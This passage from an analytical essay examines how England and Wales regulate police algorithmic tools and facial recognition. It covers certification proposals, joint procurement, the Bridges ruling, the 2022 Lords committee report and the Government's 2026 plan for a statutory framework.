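Sharpe was right that a badly designed scheme could make matters worse. Owens had told the members that the same AI could do very well on one case and get another completely wrong, so passing a laboratory test might not show that a tool would work in a crowded street. A useful certificate would have to state what the tool was tested for, on what data and what errors it made, and would have to lapse when the supplier changed the software. The national body could make its tests harder to game by keeping the test data secret, replacing it regularly, and checking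 the tool's results once forces were using it.

Deciding what counts as a pass would be harder. Taylor could not give a single acceptable rate of false positives, because he would tolerate more of them in planning staff workloads than in an investigation. Lord Ricketts asked Tucker about reports that OxRec, the Oxford model for predicting violent reoffending, had a false positive rate of 40%. Tucker did not know the case, but replied that the tolerable rate would depend on the use. One national pass mark would therefore be a mistake, but a body could set different minimum standards for different uses, or refuse to certify some uses.

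Cost is a more serious objection. One national test should be cheaper than 43 local ones of the same quality, but not all 43 forces were running good tests, so the scheme would still need new money. Fees could also drive out small companies. Owens feared that a rigid list of approved products would stop forces from helping to develop new ones, as they had helped to develop his. A limited exemption for supervised research would deal with much of this, and experimental proportionality would be most useful here. A force could try an uncertified tool under strict conditions, and the results could count towards certification.

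The Government relied on independent tests when it had them. To reassure peers about bias, Sharpe cited a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the facial recognition algorithm used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had almost undetectable bias. He also said ministers had set up a statutory code for digital forensics, according to Hansard. Neither example shows that certification would suit every police tool, but it is hard to argue that outside testing creates false confidence while citing an outside test to reassure peers.

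### When the software's output reaches court

Poor testing at the time of purchase can become a problem for a defendant years later. Lord Hope, a retired judge, told the House about hearing the appeal of a man convicted with the help of an early form of facial recognition. Problems with legal aid had left the man without an expert to challenge it. The judges set the conviction aside and allowed a retrial with expert help, where a second jury convicted him. The technology may well have been right, but he had no fair chance to challenge it at the first trial.

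Oswald returned to this subject in April 2025, when she joined a submission on software-generated evidence in criminal trials. The Ministry of Justice was then reviewing the rule that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The rule drew heavy criticism after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using figures from faulty accounting software. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs information about how the software fails, which the police force or supplier usually holds. Published results of tests done before the purchase would give the defence a starting point.

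Also in 2025, Oswald and Angela Paul wrote a report on AI in Hertfordshire police. As in Durham and the West Midlands, the subject was a single force. Individual forces still made most decisions about buying and using these tools.

### Buying together in 2026

Joint purchasing has made more progress than certification. BlueLight Commercial, a company that buys on behalf of the emergency services, has set up a framework for software that screens social media, according to its *BLC0288 Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Social Media Screening Capabilities Framework*. In a framework, one buyer agrees terms with a group of suppliers and other organisations can then order from them. This one is open to all UK police forces. A £10 million framework with two suppliers of systems for managing covert work is also open to them and is due to run from November 2025 to November 2029, according to Find Tender's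 *Framework for the Provision of Covert Management Systems* (2025). In spring 2025 BlueLight Commercial was asking companies about a national approach to digital forensics software.

These arrangements could solve some of the problems the Lords heard about. A specialist buyer acting for many forces can bargain harder over secrecy and data ownership than one force can, and can afford better technical advice. But a tool's inclusion on a framework does not prove that it is accurate, and forces remain free to buy many other tools themselves. Some technologies do undergo national testing. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, has tested facial recognition software for the police, but this falls well short of requiring every advanced tool to pass an independent test before use.

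William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned in a letter of 13 May 2026 that some forces were buying biometric technology without understanding it. His office's 2022 survey had found no evidence that forces used the police's national decision-making model when buying surveillance cameras for public places. Webster planned to repeat the survey in the summer and welcomed the proposal in the Government's police reform white paper to centralise procurement, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'*.

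## Whether police technology needs its own law

No single Act of Parliament sets out when the police in England and Wales may use an algorithmic tool. Forces rely on their general powers and on broader laws. Kit Malthouse told the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in January 2022 that if, for example, Lancashire Police wanted software to predict who was likely to commit murder, it would have to comply with the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. It would also have to answer to its police and crime commissioner. Malthouse thought this was a good deal of oversight, but the committee's members thought the police needed an Act written with these technologies in mind.

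### The case for an Act

Their argument began with the existing rules, which are scattered and mostly very general. Malthouse conceded some of this. He said governments had "scrambled a bit to catch up" over 20 years, and each had built on what was already there. Nobody had gone back to ask what structure they would have chosen if they had known what was coming.

The people who use the tools therefore have to interpret the rules alone. The members heard so much confusion about which laws and guidance applied that they described users as "making it up as they go along". Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat peer, read out the phrase in the November 2022 debate. Two forces with the same software could in good faith reach different conclusions about what the law allows.

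Courts can settle such disagreements, but only when someone brings a case. Lord Paddick, a former senior police officer, told the House that judges want clear laws to interpret, "not an absence of law that they then have to ...", according to Hansard.

The Lords committee concluded that Parliament should put general principles into an Act and that detailed regulations should set minimum standards. Ministers make regulations by statutory instrument, a kind of law that Parliament can accept or reject but can hardly ever amend. Making regulations is much quicker than passing an Act, so ministers could revise a standard for facial recognition without amending the Act itself. Oswald explained in her June 2022 article that the members chose this structure because they worried that an overly prescriptive Act could stifle innovation.

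Malthouse had raised the same worry about innovation. He told the members that legislating means being "quite prescriptive" about the circumstances. Baroness Chakrabarti had already offered him a counterexample in PACE, which governs powers such as search and arrest and is supplemented by detailed codes of practice. Malthouse agreed that much of PACE was based on principles, which rather weakens his claim. He did not rule out a law on transparency and said he would keep it under review.

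In the debate, Chakrabarti returned to PACE and said she wanted a similar law for AI before a scandal made one unavoidable. Margaret Thatcher's government passed PACE in 1984, after the Brixton riots and Lord Scarman's report on them exposed a crisis of trust in the police. Parliament has since amended it and ministers have updated its codes, but nobody proposes to repeal it.

The Human Rights Act already requires police action to be necessary and proportionate, so a new Act that only restated those principles would change very little. This is a harder objection to the Lords committee's plan than the one about innovation. Most of the plan's practical effect would have to come from the minimum standards and the national body that enforced them. Those standards would be in regulations, where Parliament has the least control, and a minister who disliked the idea might never write them. Hamwee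 acknowledged the "procedural drawbacks" of statutory instruments but still preferred them. The plan would be safer if the Act required ministers to make the regulations by a fixed date.

### What the court decided in Bridges

Both sides of this argument claim support from the case that Ed Bridges, a Liberal Democrat councillor, brought against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The technology compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Bridges objected that the police had scanned his face while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest the following March. The High Court ruled for the force in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds.

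The judges were mainly concerned that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The interference with Bridges's privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires. In the same ruling, which also dealt with NEC's secret software, the judges found fault with the force's data protection assessment but rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

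Lord Clement-Jones told the House that the technology lacked a legal basis, and cited the ruling to argue for new legislation. Lord Sharpe called the case "a compliance failure by South Wales Police". He said the court had confirmed that the technology had a legal basis in common law, which judges develop through past cases, and that the police could use it within a wider framework of human rights, data protection and equality law. The College of Policing had since published guidance on the "who" and "where" questions.

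Sharpe's reading is closer to what the judges decided. They did not say that only Parliament could fix the problem, and a tighter policy could in principle have met their criticism about discretion. The ruling therefore only weakly supports the claim that the police need a new Act to use facial recognition lawfully.

The Bridges case supports the Lords committee's point about relying on courts much better. Even with Liberty's backing, Bridges waited almost three years between the first scan he complained about and the ruling in his favour. The case dealt with one force's use of one technology, so it did not settle, for example, whether Durham's custody forecasts were lawful or how accurate they had to be. The judges identified the gap, but a professional body for the police filled it, with guidance that Parliament did not vote on. Clement-Jones called this the police "marking their own homework".

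### Where Oswald stood before 2026

Oswald initially looked to existing law, rather than new legislation, to guide the use of police technology. In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018), she argued that "old" administrative law, interpreted for a new context, could guide public bodies in developing and using algorithmic tools. Administrative law is the set of rules that courts have built up to control how officials use their discretion.

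One of these rules requires officials to consider what is relevant and ignore what is not, so a public body has to know roughly what information a tool uses. Another forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by following a fixed policy without considering the individual case. A custody officer who always followed Durham's HART forecast could break that rule, even though the force described the forecast as advice. Officials must also give reasons for some decisions, which is difficult if they cannot explain a score that influenced the decision.

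These are real constraints, and they apply even to software that nobody had thought of when judges developed them. But they work best on a single decision about a person who knows that a tool played a part in it. They are much less useful for deciding whether a police force should have bought the tool, and someone must go to court to enforce them.

*The Long Arm of the Algorithm?*, a paper by Oswald and Kyriakos Kotsoglou, a legal scholar who also works at Northumbria, dealt with facial recognition as evidence and as a trigger for police action. It came out early in 2020, between the two Bridges rulings. An officer generally needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to make an arrest, and the suspicion has to be the officer's own. A match shows only that two images are similar enough to pass a threshold that somebody chose. If officers stop whomever the software picks out, they become the "long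 arm" of the title. Rules about watchlists and camera locations, the main issue in Bridges, would not solve this problem, so a new law would also have to set how much weight an officer may give to a match.

In her June 2022 article, Oswald argued for independent scrutiny of police technology. She urged engineers, lawyers, politicians and police officers to recognise the value of this scrutiny, and said a properly constituted national body based on the West Midlands model deserved "proper consideration". She also reported the recommendation for primary legislation favourably, as a balance between the views expressed in the Government's data protection consultation, but did not call for an Act herself. Since she thought the West Midlands ethics committee precarious, it follows fairly naturally that Parliament should protect a national version in law, though this is a narrower proposal than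 an Act to govern the technology itself.

### The Government's refusal in 2022

The UK Government published its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* on 23 June 2022. Lord Hope told the House that ministers were confident that existing institutions provided enough checks and balances. Ministers also declined to require training for the police and judges, because that was a matter for the College of Policing and the Judicial College.

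The reply emphasised the Child Abuse Image Database, a national system that helps investigators sort seized images. Baroness Sanderson, who had worked on child sexual abuse policy at the Home Office, agreed that it was a great success. A case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days to review and could now take an hour. But the Home Office had helped to develop the database, piloted it and then introduced it in every force, unlike the local purchases that worried the members. She thought it would be misleading to present it as the norm. The database is arguably an example of the national approach the members wanted.

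On 6 July 2022, Baroness Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that the committee members were "disheartened" (Hamwee, 2022), which she later called the best word she could politely use. She thought ministers were more satisfied with the current position than the evidence justified. She pointed out that other recent studies had reached similar conclusions.

On 22 November the Alan Turing Institute held a workshop on the report, according to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's publications list. Some police speakers were more receptive than the ministers had been. One said that technology should have to pass an exam, as officers do to become detectives. Another participant cited thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects around 1960, to warn that a company whose product does harm can use a badly chosen test as its defence. Hamwee told the House that the workshop felt like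 an important validation of the report, but people who attend such an event are not a fair sample of police opinion.

The House debated the report six days later. Baroness Primarolo asked why the justice system could not have something like the bodies that assess medicines for the health service and regulate embryo research. Lord Ponsonby, speaking for the Labour opposition, said he agreed with all the recommendations, though he was not sure whether his role allowed him to.

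Sharpe disagreed with what he called the Lords committee's approach of "more and more legislation". He said the Government would act when the need was clear and that the existing model was "proportionate and mature". His best argument was that a government that regulated a technology before understanding it could get it wrong. The police had learned from early pilots of facial recognition, a court had identified faults and the College of Policing had written guidance, so standards had improved without a law that might have frozen an immature technology in place.

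That is a fair description of how facial recognition developed, but the people the police scanned in the meantime had little say in the experiment. Lord Blunkett, who could not attend, asked Hamwee to read out a statement urging ministers to confront the issues "before major problems arise, rather than because of them". Hamwee summed up Sharpe's reply by saying that the Government agreed with the diagnosis but not the cure.

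### Automated decisions after 2025

After Labour won the 2024 election, the first relevant change in the law came in a wider statute on data, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the rule on decisions that software makes alone. In the debate, Hamwee had quoted the older principle that nobody should be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The police may now make more decisions this way if they tell the person, let them challenge the result and arrange for a human to intervene if asked. Tighter limits still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data such as ethnicity or biometrics. A force can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if someone reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

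The 2025 Act also treats a decision as automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in it. This helps with Hamwee's complaint that clicking a button on a screen should not count as human control. But most of the tools the Lords heard about advise an officer who then decides. If that officer's involvement is meaningful, the new rules on automated decisions do not apply, however much the software influenced the result.

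### What Oswald and her colleagues asked for

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a law for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies". Ministers wanted to support the use of facial recognition with "a clearer legal framework", according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025).

The response that Oswald signed in February 2026 with McCartney, Kotsoglou and ten others is much more direct about legislation than her earlier work. Oswald and colleagues called for a new Act and warned against "the path of least resistance", by which they meant self-regulation, voluntary standards and narrow, permissive laws. They cited DNA profiling as an area where lax legislation had let police powers grow too far.

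They modelled their proposal on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes certain kinds of surveillance a crime unless the agency meets the Act's conditions. Police forces can currently try a technology, in general, if no law prevents it. Under the proposal, using one for a listed activity would be an offence unless the force had met the legal requirements.

The 13 researchers wanted Parliament to define activities and purposes, because a list of technologies would need revising almost as soon as it came into force. Their definition covers analysing a person's body or behaviour and automatically tracking things like clothing. A police force that searched camera footage for a red jacket would come under the same rules as one that searched for a face, and so would a supermarket or tram company that ran such searches to prevent crime.

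The requirements would then depend on the risk. For high-risk activities, a force would need prior permission from an independent regulator and could use only certified technology. Uses without a sound scientific basis, such as detecting emotions, would not be allowed. The researchers also wanted the police to follow rules on large sets of personal data that currently bind only the intelligence agencies.

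This definition is attractive because it is broad, but its breadth is also its main problem. It includes "monitoring" of "behavioural" information, which could cover an officer watching an ordinary security camera, and few people would want that to be a crime by default. Light requirements for low-risk activities would help, but Parliament would have to draft them carefully. The Lords committee also wanted principles for advanced tools across the justice system, and the definition may not cover all such tools. For example, it might exclude the West Midlands forecast of where knife crime would concentrate, if the model used only records of incidents and places.

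Oswald has argued for legislation herself, but she made her clearest case for it jointly with others, almost four years after the Lords report, and for a narrower group of technologies. This does not necessarily reverse her 2018 position. The 2026 proposal still relies on tests such as reasonableness and proportionality, but it would have a regulator apply them before anyone has to go to court.

Other academics supported a structure close to the one the Lords committee had proposed. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) recommended putting general rules and safeguards in an Act and the detail in secondary instruments.

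### The promised law and the argument over it

The Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 that ministers intend to create a statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies, with specific powers and duties and a single independent oversight body (*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). Home Office officials described the existing requirements as "a vast patchwork system" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), although Sharpe had called much the same arrangement mature four years earlier.

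Police would have to follow a new statutory code, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate one. Independent testers would have to check the technologies for bias. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technologies. This power is stronger than any the West Midlands ethics committee has, but the watchdog would use it after something had gone wrong. Oswald and her colleagues wanted the regulator to approve high-risk uses before they began.

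The proposed limit on live facial recognition is also looser than it sounds. Its use would have to be "intelligence led" and proportionate, and officers would need to believe that wanted people could be present in the area, which is nearly always true in a busy city centre. The Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, and the Home Office credits them with 173 arrests. Permanent cameras would be hard to justify if the Act and the code required officers to expect particular people at a particular time. If a general likelihood were enough, the law would hardly restrict them.

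In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, was planning a large expansion of AI, drones and facial recognition. He warned that updated legislation could hold back progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026). His concern is reasonable if an Act lists permitted technologies and Parliament is slow to update it. But clear powers could help the police, because a force that knows what it may do is less likely to lose a legal challenge like Bridges. The Home Office presents the framework as a way to help forces adopt new technology consistently.

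Campaigners feared the opposite, that a new law would legitimise expansion without limiting it. A week before Rowley's warning, Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) covered a joint letter from digital rights groups setting out what they considered the minimum human rights protections for facial recognition. Liberty's petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, goes further than the Home Office plan because it covers all police AI, including software that predicts crime. Liberty wants independent testing before use, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and a properly resourced regulator to enforce the rules. Oswald and her colleagues had asked ministers to reassure them that more facial recognition was not a foregone conclusion. The Government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of vans equipped for it.

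Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but listed questions ministers had left open. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money.

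The Government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, when Webster made his statement. Eight days later, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether police technology delivers the benefits forces expect, according to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026).
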